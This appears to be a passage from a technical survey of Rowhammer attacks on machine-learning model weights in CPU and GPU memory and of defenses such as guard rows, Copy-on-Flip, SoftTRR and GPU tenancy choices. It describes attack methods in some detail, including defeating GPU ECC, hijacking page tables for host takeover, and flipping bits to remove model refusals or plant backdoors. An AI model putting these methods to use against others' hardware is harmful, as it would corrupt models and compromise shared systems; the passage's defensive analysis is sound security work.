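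DRAM-Locker reports the same accuracy for ResNet-20 as with DNN-Defender, 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips. This is possible only if swaps rarely fail. If 9.6% of attempts got through, 1,150 attempts would produce about 110 flips, over five times as many as the unprotected network needed to fail. In the paper's test of this worst case, accuracy did fall, but only after more attempts than without protection. The paper also estimates that, at a threshold of 1,000, the defense would keep the attacker's chance of flipping the intended bit below 1% for over 500 days, even with a 10% error rate.

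Neither DNN-Defender nor DRAM-Locker works on existing computers, because both need a modified memory controller that can copy rows inside the memory. DRAM-Locker also needs new processor instructions. Both evaluations used circuit and system simulators, so no one has tested either defense against Rowhammer on a real chip.

### Keeping sensitive bits off weak cells

Operators can get some of the same benefit on ordinary machines by testing the memory for weak cells and choosing where each page of weights goes. In the search by Yao and colleagues, the attacker skips a weight bit unless some page frame has a weak cell at exactly that position that flips in the required direction. A defender can do the opposite and look for a frame where no weak cell would flip any of the page's sensitive bits.

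This leaves far more usable memory than the defense by Roy and colleagues, which avoids every frame with known weak cells. If a frame has 34 weak cells among its 32,768 bits, as in the calculation by Tol and colleagues, the chance that a weak cell coincides with a page's single sensitive bit is 34/32,768, or 0.1%. For a page with 100 sensitive bits, the chance of at least one match is about 10%, so nine out of ten frames would be safe to use. The true figures are lower because a weak cell must also flip in the harmful direction.

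No one has published a test of this bit-by-bit version. It requires complete lists of weak cells and sensitive bits, and both lists are likely to have gaps. An attacker who can adapt to the available cells, as in ROBBIN, would look for a combination that the defender considered harmless.

### Copy-on-Flip: moving data after corrected errors

Copy-on-Flip uses the error-correcting codes (ECC) in server memory and doesn't require weak cells to be identified in advance. These codes typically correct one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detect two, but three flips can go undetected. An attacker trying to get past the code therefore looks for three weak cells in the same word, testing them one at a time to avoid crashing the machine.

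Di Dio, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Copy-on-Flip*, use the corrected errors from this search as a warning. When the memory controller corrects a bit, it notifies the operating system. On the first correction in a page, Copy-on-Flip marks the page. On the second, it does the following:

1. It pauses all user programs.
2. It copies the data to another page frame and updates the page tables, so programs keep using the same virtual addresses.
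3. It takes the old frame out of use permanently.
4. It lets the programs continue.

Copy-on-Flip takes the frame away before the attacker finds a third weak cell, so it intervenes during the search for weak cells, earlier than other placement defenses. It counts corrections per page instead of per word because many memory controllers report only the page. As a result, it retires some frames whose two weak cells lie in different words and pose little danger, but the paper found that this had little effect.

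The Linux prototype takes about 600 lines of code. It slowed standard processor benchmarks by 0.2%, web browsers by 1.1%, and, in the worst case, a fully loaded web server by about 11%. Much of the work went into making the kernel's own data movable, since the kernel often refers to it by physical address.

Di Dio and colleagues did not test the defense on model weights, but weights suit it well. They are stored in user memory or the page cache, both of which the prototype can move. The memory controller detects a flipped bit only when a program reads the word containing it. A language model reads nearly all its weights for every token, so the controller would detect an error in them within a fraction of a second.

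ECC also makes single-flip attacks harder, because an attacker who needs one particular flip in a 16-bit model would have to produce three flips within the same group of four weights. An attacker can still hammer blindly, but this will most likely crash the machine, which the defense doesn't aim to prevent. The defense provides no protection on memory without ECC.

The code is public, but VUSec's *Copy-on-Flip* page warns that it is tailored to the researchers' test machine. On other hardware, an operator has to change both the settings and the code.

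### SoftTRR: refreshing chosen rows in software

SoftTRR (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) is a Linux kernel module that protects page tables by refreshing the rows that hold them when nearby rows are opened too often. It works like target row refresh but tracks every row near the data it protects, so an attacker can't overwhelm it by hammering many rows at once.

The SoftTRR module finds all pages within six rows of a page table and sets an otherwise unused bit in the entries that map them. The next access to such a page triggers an exception that passes control to the kernel. SoftTRR then adds one to a counter for each nearby page-table row. When a counter reaches its limit, SoftTRR refreshes the counter's row. Memory farther away works at full speed. SoftTRR slowed a set of processor benchmarks by 0.75% on average, and its own data took up a few hundred kilobytes on a web server.

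SoftTRR stopped three representative attacks on page tables but leaves all other rows unprotected, including weights. An adapted version could protect weight rows and monitor only other tenants' pages, so the model server would cause no exceptions when it read its own weights. For a contiguous block of weights, SoftTRR would have to monitor the six rows beyond each edge. The operator could achieve the same separation without tracking by leaving those rows empty. The adaptation would be more useful for weights scattered among other tenants' pages on a machine without a suitable allocator.

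The following table compares the five approaches:

| Defense | Works on existing machines | Tested on model weights | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-Defender | No | In simulation | 0.02% more chip area |
| DRAM-Locker | No | In simulation | 56 KB of fast memory, 0.02% more chip area |
| Avoiding weak frames | Yes | Yes, on three memory modules | 7.1% to 60.9% of tested pages closed to weights |
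| Copy-on-Flip | Yes, with ECC memory | No | 0.2% slowdown on processor benchmarks, about 11% at worst |
| SoftTRR | Yes | No | 0.75% slowdown on processor benchmarks |

### An attacker who knows the protected set

The main objection to selective protection is that an attacker can run the same search as the defender, skip the protected bits and attack the next most vulnerable ones. Rakin and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. They trained a network to withstand bit flips, but it became no more robust. They argued that with about 93 million bits to choose from, some vulnerable ones will always remain.

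Zhou and colleagues tested DNN-Defender in a simulation where the attacker first tries every protected bit without success and then moves on to unprotected ones. On the image classifier VGG-11, the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage when 8,000 bits were protected instead of 2,000. With 24,000 protected bits, additional flips did no more harm than random ones.

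Whether a sixfold increase in the number of flips needed stops an attack depends on the memory. If an attacker needs 20 additional flips when 2,000 bits are protected, the increase means about 120 when 8,000 are protected. Tol and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds to hammer one row. At that rate, if each flip lies in a different row, the attack would take 48 seconds instead of 8, which is hardly an obstacle. But on memory with very few weak cells, such as the graphics card on which Coalson and colleagues used two, the attacker might never find 120 suitable ones.

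#### From protected bits to protected rows

The 24,000 bits that Zhou and colleagues describe as about 4% of VGG-11 are closer to 0.03% of it. The convolutional layers alone have 9.2 million weights, or 74 million bits in 8-bit form, whereas a 4% share would mean the whole model had only 600,000 bits.

That sounds very cheap, but the hardware has to protect whole rows. The 9.2 million weights fill about 1,125 rows of 8 KiB. If n protected bits lie at random positions, the share of rows that contain at least one of them is about

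1 − e^(−n/1125).

For the numbers of bits in the experiment, this gives:

| Protected bits | Share of the bits | Share of rows that need protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.003% | 83% |
| 8,000 | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 24,000 | 0.03% | practically 100% |

Sensitive bits tend to cluster, so the real shares of rows are probably lower. Even so, a list long enough to stop the adaptive attacker may cover most of a small model, in which case the defense would no longer be selective. The defense could also be stronger than the bit-by-bit simulation suggests, because the other bits in those rows would also be protected.

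#### Large language models

A large model would need a smaller share of its rows protected. In the 8-billion-weight example, 24,000 bits would occupy only 1.2% of the 1.95 million rows, even if each bit were in a separate row. But no one has measured how the effort an attack requires rises with the number of protected rows in a language model.

The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that many of the critical bits in Llama 3.1 8B lay in a single weight matrix. They then excluded that matrix from their search, as if it were perfectly protected, and still found 18 single-bit flips that each reduced accuracy to near zero. Most were in the corresponding matrix of the neighboring layer. They concluded that protecting one part of a model may not help much.

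Each of these matrices has 58.7 million weights and fills 14,336 rows in 16-bit form. Protecting both in full would mean covering 28,672 rows, slightly more than DNN-Defender's limit at a threshold of 4,000. The defender could protect only the few dozen rows with known critical bits, but the attacker could then search the remaining rows. A round of the search took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card, even for a model with 14 billion weights. The defender, however, has to keep swapping every protected row for as long as the model runs.

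The defender also has to guess the attacker's goal. Progressive bit search finds bits that reduce accuracy, and these may not include the bits an attacker would flip to remove refusals or plant a backdoor. Coalson and colleagues had to design a new measure of success because of this difference in goals.

In their tests of another defense, clipping every weight to its layer's original range reduced the attack's average success on three models from 87.2% to 9.6%. When the attacker adapted by choosing only flips that stayed within the range, success rose to 70.2%. Like selective protection, this defense relied on a prediction about which flips would be harmful.

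#### When random flips are enough

DNN-Defender and DRAM-Locker aim to make a targeted attack no more effective than random flips. This is a reasonable goal for image classifiers with 8-bit weights, but random flips are not always harmless. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 simulations in which each bit of a small language model's 8-bit weights had a 0.03% chance of flipping. The model's ability to predict text collapsed in 26 of them (5.2%), and the paper traces these failures to individual bits that could each cause the collapse alone. That rate means well over 100,000 flips per run, far more than a typical Rowhammer attack causes, so the result mainly confirms that such bits exist.

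Models with floating-point weights are harder to protect this way. Rakin and colleagues found that one flip in the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen weight was enough to disable a floating-point ResNet-18. An 8 KiB row holds 4,096 16-bit weights, so if most top exponent bits are dangerous, every row needs protection and ranking the rows is of little use.

Selective protection works best when the sensitive numbers are few and easy to identify, like the small groups of wide-format numbers that Abumandour and colleagues attacked in 8-bit models. These numbers filled fewer than 20 pages in ResNet18. An operator could place those pages on frames without known weak cells, even on a module where most frames have some. An attacker who can choose individual bits could still attack the 8-bit weights.

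An operator who controls placement has little reason to protect only the most sensitive rows, since guard rows around a contiguous block protect all 8 billion weights in the earlier example and take up 8 MiB of memory. Ranking rows by sensitivity saves more when each protected row adds continuing overhead, as it does with swapping.

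## Isolating weights in GPU memory

Guard rows and separate memory regions could also protect weights in GPU memory, but the CPU versions don't work there because the GPU's driver, rather than the operating system, decides where data goes. NVIDIA, the largest GPU maker, doesn't publish how its memory addresses map to rows.

Since 2025, researchers have flipped bits in weights on NVIDIA GPUs, taken over whole GPUs through their page tables, and defeated error correction. For now, operators mainly protect weights by keeping other tenants off the GPU.

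### How the driver places data

The GPU driver normally allocates memory in 2 MB pages. NVIDIA's software doesn't reveal the pages' physical addresses, even to an administrator. An operator therefore can't see which rows hold the weights or who owns the rows beside them.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) recovered part of the mapping on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, by timing memory accesses. Reading two addresses takes longer if they lie in different rows of the same bank, because the bank must close one row before opening the other. Each 256-byte piece of memory lies in a single row, and the next piece lies in another bank. A bank has 65,536 rows of 2 KB, or 128 MB, so the card must have 384 banks. A global row across all of them would hold 768 KB.

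The distance between pieces of the same row varies irregularly, and Lin and colleagues suspect that a formula mixing many address bits is the cause. Mapping one bank took them four hours, but for very large allocations the mapping stayed the same after restarts, so an attacker could reuse it. They suggest that the driver could place data differently on every run. Attackers would then have to repeat the mapping, but address translation might slow down.

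### GPUHammer: the first flips in GPU weights

GPU memory is harder to hammer than CPU memory because a read takes about 300 nanoseconds, four to five times as long as on a CPU, and the A6000 refreshes each row every 23 milliseconds. GPUHammer compensates by hammering from many threads at once. It also opens more rows than the memory's built-in protection can track.

Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks for about 30 hours each, with error correction off. Eight bits flipped, and the lowest Rowhammer threshold was about 12,300 row activations.

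Eight bit flips were enough to ruin a model. In the test, the attacker and victim took turns using the same GPU, and the victim ran image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The RAPIDS Memory Manager, an allocator popular in machine learning, supplied the memory and reused freed memory immediately. The attacker could therefore free memory containing a weak cell and have the victim's weights placed there, as with Linux's lists of freed page frames. The team tried up to 50 times per model, shifting the weights each time, which took about 30 minutes.

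The damage depended on which bit flipped. Two of the four flips tested hit the top exponent bit of a weight. One reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other reduced it to 0.02%. Averaged over five classifiers, accuracy fell from 71% to less than 0.1%. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Models with 32-bit weights had no serious damage because none of the eight flips lined up with their top exponent bit.

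An allocator that holds back freed memory, or reuses it in random order, would make this placement harder but use more memory. It would protect large models less well. The example model with 8 billion weights would fill 31% of an A6000, so even with fully random placement, a given weak cell would have a 31% chance of lying under the weights. If that cell lined up with a top exponent bit, the attacker could use almost any weight stored there. The attacker would still need a neighboring row, so keeping tenants' rows apart protects more reliably than unpredictable reuse.

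### GPUBreach: reaching the weights through page tables

A GPU also stores its page tables in its own memory. An attacker who flips the right bit in their own page table can redirect one of its entries to another page table, then rewrite that second table to gain access to all the memory on the card.

*GPUBreach* describes how the driver's placement rules make this possible, using a version of NVIDIA's open-source driver modified to record where page tables go. The driver groups page tables into 2 MB regions and puts the first region 64 to 128 MB away from the program's data, too far for hammering to reach. Once that region is full, the driver takes the next one from the same pool as ordinary data, so a page table can end up beside rows that the attacker controls.

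Unified memory makes it feasible to fill a region. It lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses and moves pages between them as needed, sometimes in pieces of 4 KB or 64 KB. With 4 KB pages, 1 GB of data is enough to fill a region. Filling one with 2 MB pages should be nearly impossible, because each entry takes up 16 bytes, so a full region describes 256 GB of data, more than the card can hold.

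Hammering six banks of an A6000 produced 34 bit flips, nine of them usable in the attack. The search took about three hours per usable flip. After that, gaining control of the card's memory took less than 20 seconds.

With this access, an attacker can read a tenant's weights or overwrite them without further hammering. The researchers also changed a single branch in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, which reduced model accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. A checksum of the weights would not detect this change because the weights stay intact.

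The attack can also spread to the host computer. NVIDIA's driver trusted some of the data that the card wrote, and the researchers used this to gain administrator rights. This worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, was on. Guard rows around the weights would not prevent this if page tables could still be next to an attacker's data.

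#### Keeping page tables out of reach

The most direct remedy in *GPUBreach* is for the driver to keep all page tables permanently separate from data. The paper doesn't report the overhead, but the memory needed should be small. A 48 GB card has about 12.6 million pages of 4 KB. At 8 bytes per entry, their page tables would take up 96 MB, or 0.2% of the card's memory.

An attacker could still exhaust such a reserve by requesting memory so that most page tables are nearly empty. Once the reserve is full, the driver would have to refuse further requests instead of falling back on the shared pool. It would also need a limit for each tenant so that one couldn't use up the whole reserve. Page tables could also disturb each other, as in PTHammer. *GPUBreach* describes this as possible in theory but harder on GPUs, because their memory responds more slowly.

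Another option is to restrict small pages, so that an attacker needs more data to fill a region:

| Smallest page size allowed | Data needed to fill one 2 MB region |
|---|---|
| 4 KB | 1 GB |
| 64 KB | 16 GB |
| 2 MB | 256 GB |

On an A6000, the driver would have to forbid 64 KB pages as well as 4 KB pages, since 16 GB fits easily into the card's memory. Access could then take up to 256 times as long in programs that exchange data between CPU and GPU through unified memory.

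Turning off unified memory also blocks this attack, but programs that depend on unified memory stop working. That may be acceptable on a card that only runs models that fit in its memory. Unified memory has to be off for every tenant, because the attacker uses it in its own program. Even then, an attacker can still hammer weights directly.

### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

Until August 2026, operators could take the simpler step of turning on ECC instead of isolating weights. This worked because early GPU attacks produced so few flips that two almost never fell into the same protected group of bits. GPUHammer produced 2 flips per bank on the A6000, and GPUBreach produced 5.6. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, raised this to about 95 by hammering victim rows from both sides. That attack and a fourth, GeForge, also changed GPU page tables and took over the host, but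 only with the IOMMU off.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then increased the number of flips by several orders of magnitude. Earlier attacks spent much of their time opening decoy rows to distract the memory's built-in protection. GPUThor opens the aggressor rows far more often than the decoys, about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. The team hammered four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off:

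| Card | Flips per GB | Groups with two flips | Groups with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

A group here is 16 bytes of data, the unit that NVIDIA's ECC seems to protect with one extra byte. In total, the team found 387 double flips, which ECC could detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it could miss.

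Finding a useful bit flip also became much faster. With ECC off, a complete page-table attack on the A6000, including the search for weak cells, took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. An operator can therefore no longer rely on a tenant leaving before finding a weak cell.

#### What happens with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could turn on ECC only for their own A6000, because the provider of the other three cards didn't allow it. Hammering four banks produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, in which three bits flipped in the same group. ECC handled this as a single-bit error and flipped a fourth bit to correct it, leaving four wrong bits in the data without stopping any program.

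Uncorrectable errors are also dangerous because the card keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects one, and programs can use the damaged data during that time. If the damage is in a page table, an attacker has enough time to change the host's memory. Of the 94 errors, 26 had flips in positions suitable for this attack.

The team gained administrator rights on the host through silent corruption, even with the IOMMU on, and through uncorrectable errors, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable flips without triggering the card's error handling took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The attacker had sole use of the card, so these tests don't directly show an attack on another tenant's weights with ECC on.

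ECC still makes direct attacks on weights much harder. In tests on the A6000, 57,247 bits flipped in four banks with ECC off, compared with a single silent corruption with ECC on. To change a 16-bit weight unnoticed, an attacker needs three bit flips within the same group of eight weights and has little choice over which bits flip.

Crashing the model is far easier. On the tested cards, an uncorrectable error stops every program and makes the card unusable until someone resets it. The attack caused about one such error per hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, as in one study of a cloud system, the card is out of service 23% of the time.

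The card's built-in row replacement doesn't solve this problem. After an uncorrectable error, the next reset replaces the affected row with a spare. This resembles Copy-on-Flip, but it reacts only after ECC has failed to repair the data. Each bank has eight spare rows, and hammering used up all eight in one bank within 18 hours. Further errors in that bank stayed in place, which made them easier for an attacker to reuse.

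In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. It takes up about 6% of the card's memory. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out cards of this kind with ECC off by default, so customers have reason to check the setting.

### Cards on which no bits flipped

GPUThor caused no flips on several other cards:

| Memory type | Cards without flips |
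|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40 and several workstation cards of the newer Ada generation |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | A30 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips on top of each other and is common in server cards. The earlier GPUHammer tests also found no bit flips on an A100, a server card with HBM2e memory. The GPUThor tests didn't include a card with GDDR7.

These results don't prove that the cards are safe, because the team mapped only 1 GB of memory on each and used attack patterns designed for other hardware. The A10 and RTX 3080 Mobile belong to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards and also use GDDR6, so neither the generation nor the memory type is enough to tell whether a card is vulnerable.

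Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which HBM2 bits flipped after about 20,000 row activations, so HBM2 is vulnerable in principle. HBM2e, HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have built-in error correction, which can hide single bit flips from users and researchers. An operator can treat a card with no known flips as lower risk, but should still keep untrusted tenants away from the weights.

### Ways of sharing a card

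How tenants share a card determines whether one can hold rows next to another's weights.

Time slicing lets programs take turns using the whole GPU. A common setting gives each program 250 milliseconds, or about eleven refresh windows on the A6000. Programs keep their memory between turns, so an attacker can hammer rows beside the weights while the model is idle.

**Multi-Process Service (MPS)** runs several programs at the same time. Their data is stored in the same memory, so rows belonging to different programs can also be adjacent. *GPUBreach* lists both arrangements as vulnerable to its attack.

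**Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides a card into smaller ones in hardware. According to Lin and colleagues, it splits memory by channel, so different tenants never use the same bank and can't hammer each other's data. But each tenant gets only a share of the card's bandwidth. *GPUBreach* leaves open whether a tenant could escape its partition by corrupting a page table. MIG is mainly available on server cards with HBM, so it doesn't help owners of the four workstation cards.

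**Whole-card tenancy** gives one customer the entire card, so no other tenant has memory rows on it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also works this way, assigning one or more cards to a single protected virtual machine.

| Sharing method | Can another tenant hold rows next to the weights? | Remaining concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Yes | Direct hammering and page-table attacks |
| MPS | Yes | Direct hammering and page-table attacks |
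| MIG | No | Nobody has tested page-table attacks across partitions |
| Whole card | No | The tenant's own untrusted code can attack the card and the host |

Whole-card tenancy doesn't protect a model from untrusted code that the same customer runs on the card. If that customer can take over a host shared with others, weights in the host's memory or on its other cards may also be at risk. If the provider assigns the card to a virtual machine, NVIDIA's driver normally runs inside that machine. An attack on the driver should then compromise only the customer's own system, as long as the IOMMU confines the card to that virtual machine.

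Virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share one card, need a separate check. Unified memory is off when several virtual GPUs take turns on a card, which blocks the attack in *GPUBreach* but doesn't by itself keep the tenants' memory rows apart.

### NVIDIA's guidance

NVIDIA published its first notice on GPU Rowhammer in July 2025, in response to GPUHammer. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes NVIDIA as saying that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". Owners of older cards had to turn ECC on themselves. Newer Hopper and Blackwell cards that have error correction built into their memory chips use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

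GPUThor made that advice insufficient. NVIDIA issued a second notice on August 21, 2026, as The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research in the United States, summarizes its recommendations:

- Turn on ECC on every card that supports it.
- Turn on the IOMMU and verify that it restricts the card's access to main memory.
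- Use data center products where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows.
- Review how tenants share cards.

OSG adds that ECC is not a complete defense and that a driver update alone can't fully fix the problem. NVIDIA's advice on the IOMMU is sound because the IOMMU blocks the attacks that write directly to main memory. But GPUBreach and the silent corruption in GPUThor both gave attackers administrator rights with the IOMMU on, so the driver also has to check any data it receives from the card.

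Monitoring also has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops. The card doesn't replace a row in response to a silent corruption, so an administrator who watches only for replaced rows would miss it. A sudden rise in corrected errors is still a useful warning, because an attacker usually causes many single flips while looking for a double or triple one.

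Avoiding shared GPUs is safer than trying to detect an attack in time. EGI SVG (2026), the security group of a European research computing network, gave this advice in April 2026, four months before the details of GPUThor became public. It also recommended turning on ECC and limiting who can use the GPUs.

### What an isolating driver would need

A GPU driver could in principle do what Siloz and Citadel do for main memory. The papers on GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor all suggest that such defenses could work with driver support, but none of them names an existing GPU defense of this kind.

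Isolating weights in GPU memory first requires an accurate map from addresses to rows. NVIDIA presumably has this map. An outside developer could modify the open-source driver but would have to infer the map from timing measurements. At four hours per bank, mapping all 384 banks of an A6000 one after another would take 64 days, unless the banks follow a common pattern.

The driver would also have to know which rows are physically adjacent. In the GPUThor tests, bits mostly flipped within 15 rows of the aggressor, according to the row numbers the team had worked out. The true blast radius is probably much smaller, since the memory seems to arrange its rows physically in a different order. Without knowing that order, a cautious design would leave at least 16 rows empty on each side of the weights. The design would also have to account for the spare rows that replace faulty ones.

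These guard rows would use little memory. If every page occupied the same row numbers in all banks, the model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would fill about 20,350 global rows of an A6000. Sixteen guard rows at each edge would take up 24 MB, or 0.16% of the protected block. The irregular mapping may not follow this layout, in which case the weights would have more edges to guard.

Row and page boundaries don't match either. Under the same assumption, a 2 MB page covers two and two-thirds global rows, so adjacent pages can share a row. Three pages fill exactly eight rows, so the driver could allocate memory to tenants in units of 6 MB.

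Separating tenants by subarray, as Siloz does, would make guard rows unnecessary, but the driver would need to know where the subarrays begin and end. GPUThor produces enough flips on the four vulnerable cards that hammering could plausibly be used to find these boundaries, though no one has published such a search.

Finally, the driver would have to know which tenant each request comes from and keep page tables in their own region. A memory manager running above the driver, such as RAPIDS, could undo this separation if it took one large block from the driver and divided it among several tenants, because their data would be next to each other again. Each tenant would need its own block.

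Until such a driver exists, a model server could request a larger buffer than it needs and leave both ends empty. This helps only if the driver places the buffer in one unbroken stretch of physical memory, which the server can't verify. The workaround also leaves page tables exposed. Nobody has tested it, and it is a poor substitute for giving the model its own GPU.

### Weights damaged before they reach the card

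A GPU assigned to a single tenant can still receive corrupted weights. A model server usually reads the weight file into main memory and then copies the data to the GPU, so if a bit flips in main memory before the copy, the GPU gets the wrong value.

Lin and colleagues list *PRowhammer: Propagating Bit-flips from CPU to GPU*, a 2026 paper by Shukla, Roy and colleagues, among the known attacks on machine-learning models.

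If Rowhammer flips a bit in the weights in main memory before they are copied to the GPU, ECC on the card can't detect the error, because the card calculates its check bits from data that is already wrong. Isolating GPU memory doesn't help either. The damage can also last much longer than the attack, because repairing the copy in main memory doesn't correct the weights on the card until the server loads the model again.

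A model that runs entirely on a GPU therefore still needs the defenses for main memory. The server should load the weights from memory that other tenants can't share or hammer. The load-time checksum should run after the weights are copied to the GPU, since an earlier check would miss any bit that flipped between the check and the copy.

Some servers keep part of a model in main memory because the whole model doesn't fit in GPU memory. Unified memory can have the same effect, since the driver moves the least recently used pages to main memory when GPU memory is full. Weights in main memory are exposed to hammering from the CPU for as long as the model runs, so they need the same guard rows or separate memory regions as a model that runs on the CPU.

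## Attacks that remain after isolation

An operator can stop other tenants from sharing the weight file, surround the weights with guard rows or put them in their own subarrays, and add protection for the most sensitive rows. Attackers then have to find an assumption behind these defenses that doesn't hold. Half-Double flipped bits across a single guard row, and any layout that relies on row numbers can fail if the DRAM remaps rows. Other attacks reach much farther than a few rows, start inside the protected region, or damage something other than the weights that the model needs.

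### Disturbance along columns

Guard rows work only if bit flips stay within a few rows of the aggressor, and Siloz works only if the flips stay within the aggressor's subarray. ColumnDisturb, a fault described in October 2025, violates both assumptions.

The cells in one column of a subarray share a wire called a bitline, which connects them to the sensing circuits. Opening a row sets the voltage on its bitlines. The other cells on those bitlines are switched off, but their transistors leak slightly, so a cell can lose its bit if the voltage stays unfavorable for long enough. An attacker can cause this by opening a row repeatedly or by holding it open.

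*CODA* (2026) explains that the effect crosses subarray boundaries because neighboring subarrays share the sensing circuits between them. In the tests in *ColumnDisturb* (2025), one aggressor row caused flips in all 3,072 rows of three consecutive subarrays. The flips in the subarray above were in different columns from those in the subarray below, which fits this explanation because each neighbor shares a different set of columns with the middle subarray. The refresh-based protections that manufacturers use cover at most four rows on each side of an aggressor.

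ColumnDisturb is slow on current chips. The first bits flipped after 63.6 milliseconds, just inside DDR4's standard refresh window of 64 milliseconds. A machine that refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds would recharge those cells before they flipped. The researchers also controlled the memory chips directly with test equipment, which is easier than attacking through a running operating system. This may be why Siloz's hammering test found no flips outside the attacker's subarrays, although that test looked for Rowhammer patterns, not ColumnDisturb. The margin is shrinking, however, because the first flip came up to five times sooner in newer chips than in older ones.

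Counting each row's activations wouldn't reliably catch an attack. *CODA* assumes that any row in a subarray can disturb the neighboring subarrays, so an attacker can spread the row activations across a whole subarray. Its example bank has 131,072 rows in 256 subarrays, or 512 rows in each. About 620,000 row activations fit into 32 milliseconds. Spread evenly over one subarray, they come to about 1,200 per row, well below the Rowhammer thresholds a counter would use.

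Isolation can still work if the gap is wide enough. *CODA* also assumes that flips reach only the adjacent subarrays. If so, one empty subarray on each side of the weights would protect them. On the example server with 1 GiB subarray groups, the two empty groups would take up 2 GiB, or 1.6% of memory. Eight guard rows would take up only 8 MiB, but they don't protect against flips in adjacent subarrays.

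Much more memory is lost if every tenant needs such a gap. If each virtual machine has k groups and one empty group follows it, the share of memory lost is 1/(k + 1). That is 6% for virtual machines with 16 groups and 50% for those with one. An operator could instead refresh memory more often, which slows the machine and uses more power. *CODA* and *ColumnKeeper* (2026) propose countermeasures to ColumnDisturb.

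### Rows held open for longer

RowPress, which researchers described in 2023, flips bits by keeping a row open for a long time instead of opening it very often. In their tests of 164 DDR4 chips, the technique reduced the number of openings needed by a factor of ten to a hundred under realistic conditions. In extreme cases, a single opening was enough. They also used an ordinary program to flip bits on a DDR4 computer where conventional hammering had failed.

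RowPress still flips bits in nearby rows, so it does little to weaken guard rows that are wide enough, and separate subarrays should contain it too. It is a bigger problem for defenses that count row accesses. SoftTRR, for example, refreshes a row after a certain number of accesses to its neighbors. If the number of row openings needed to flip a bit falls from 10,000 to 100, a counter set for the old threshold triggers a refresh far too late.

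Defenses that refresh or move rows on a fixed schedule may work better against RowPress. An attacker who needs a hundredth of the openings but holds the row open a hundred times as long for each one finishes no sooner. DNN-Defender's schedule depends on how long an attack takes, so using it against RowPress would require measuring the duration of that attack as well.

### Hammering from inside the domain

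Isolation keeps the attacker's memory away from the weights, but an attacker can still make a program inside the protected region do the hammering. Throwhammer, a network attack by Tatar and colleagues, is the clearest precedent. The attacker ran no code on the victim's machine. Bits flipped after the server's own network card made about 560,000 memory accesses in 64 milliseconds. The researchers used the flips to take control of a key-value server, which stores and returns small pieces of data.

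The attacks on weights described so far all ran the attacker's own code on the victim's hardware, rather than hammering an inference server through prompts or network traffic alone. Inference servers do have some of what a network attack would need, because large models often run on several machines that exchange data through remote direct memory access. Those connections normally link only the operator's own machines, so an outside user would first have to break into one of them.

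Prompts give an attacker much less control. Users can most directly affect which embeddings the server reads, because each token in a prompt makes it look up that token's list of weights. An embedding of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8 KiB, which the memory controller spreads over many banks, so each lookup opens roughly one row per bank.

In *Memory Band-Aid*, Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues consider patterns with nine aggressor rows, which can get past target row refresh. For the ten DDR4 modules in their analysis, such a pattern needs at least 63,000 row openings within 64 milliseconds. To reach that rate through embedding lookups, the server would have to process about 984,000 prompt tokens per second, far more than a CPU server can manage. The processor would also keep frequently used embeddings in its cache and read them without opening any row.

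Shared prompts don't help an attacker much either. Many servers store the intermediate results for a prompt that several users share. If 100 users share a prompt and the server generates 50 tokens per second for each, it reads those results at most 5,000 times per second, or 320 times in 64 milliseconds.

Network buffers are a more plausible route for a Rowhammer attack on the weights than the model's own calculations. ALIS or a second Siloz virtual machine can isolate those buffers from the weights, but weights that share an isolation domain with the buffers remain exposed.

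An attacker can also make the operating system hammer memory. PTHammer does this through page tables, and Fiedler and colleagues mention attacks that misuse the kernel's interfaces. These attacks threaten isolated weights only if the kernel's rows are next to them. An allocator must therefore treat kernel rows as possible aggressor rows, even though the attacker can't read them.

### Flips in the code that runs the model

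Protecting the weights doesn't protect the instructions that process them. GPUBreach changed a single branch in a GPU library to ruin a model, and the same kind of attack works in main memory.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, used Rowhammer to flip one bit in library code that PyTorch and TensorFlow depend on. The attack needs no knowledge of the model, since every model that uses the library runs the same code. It reduced image classifiers to random guessing, from the small LeNet to the larger ResNet-50.

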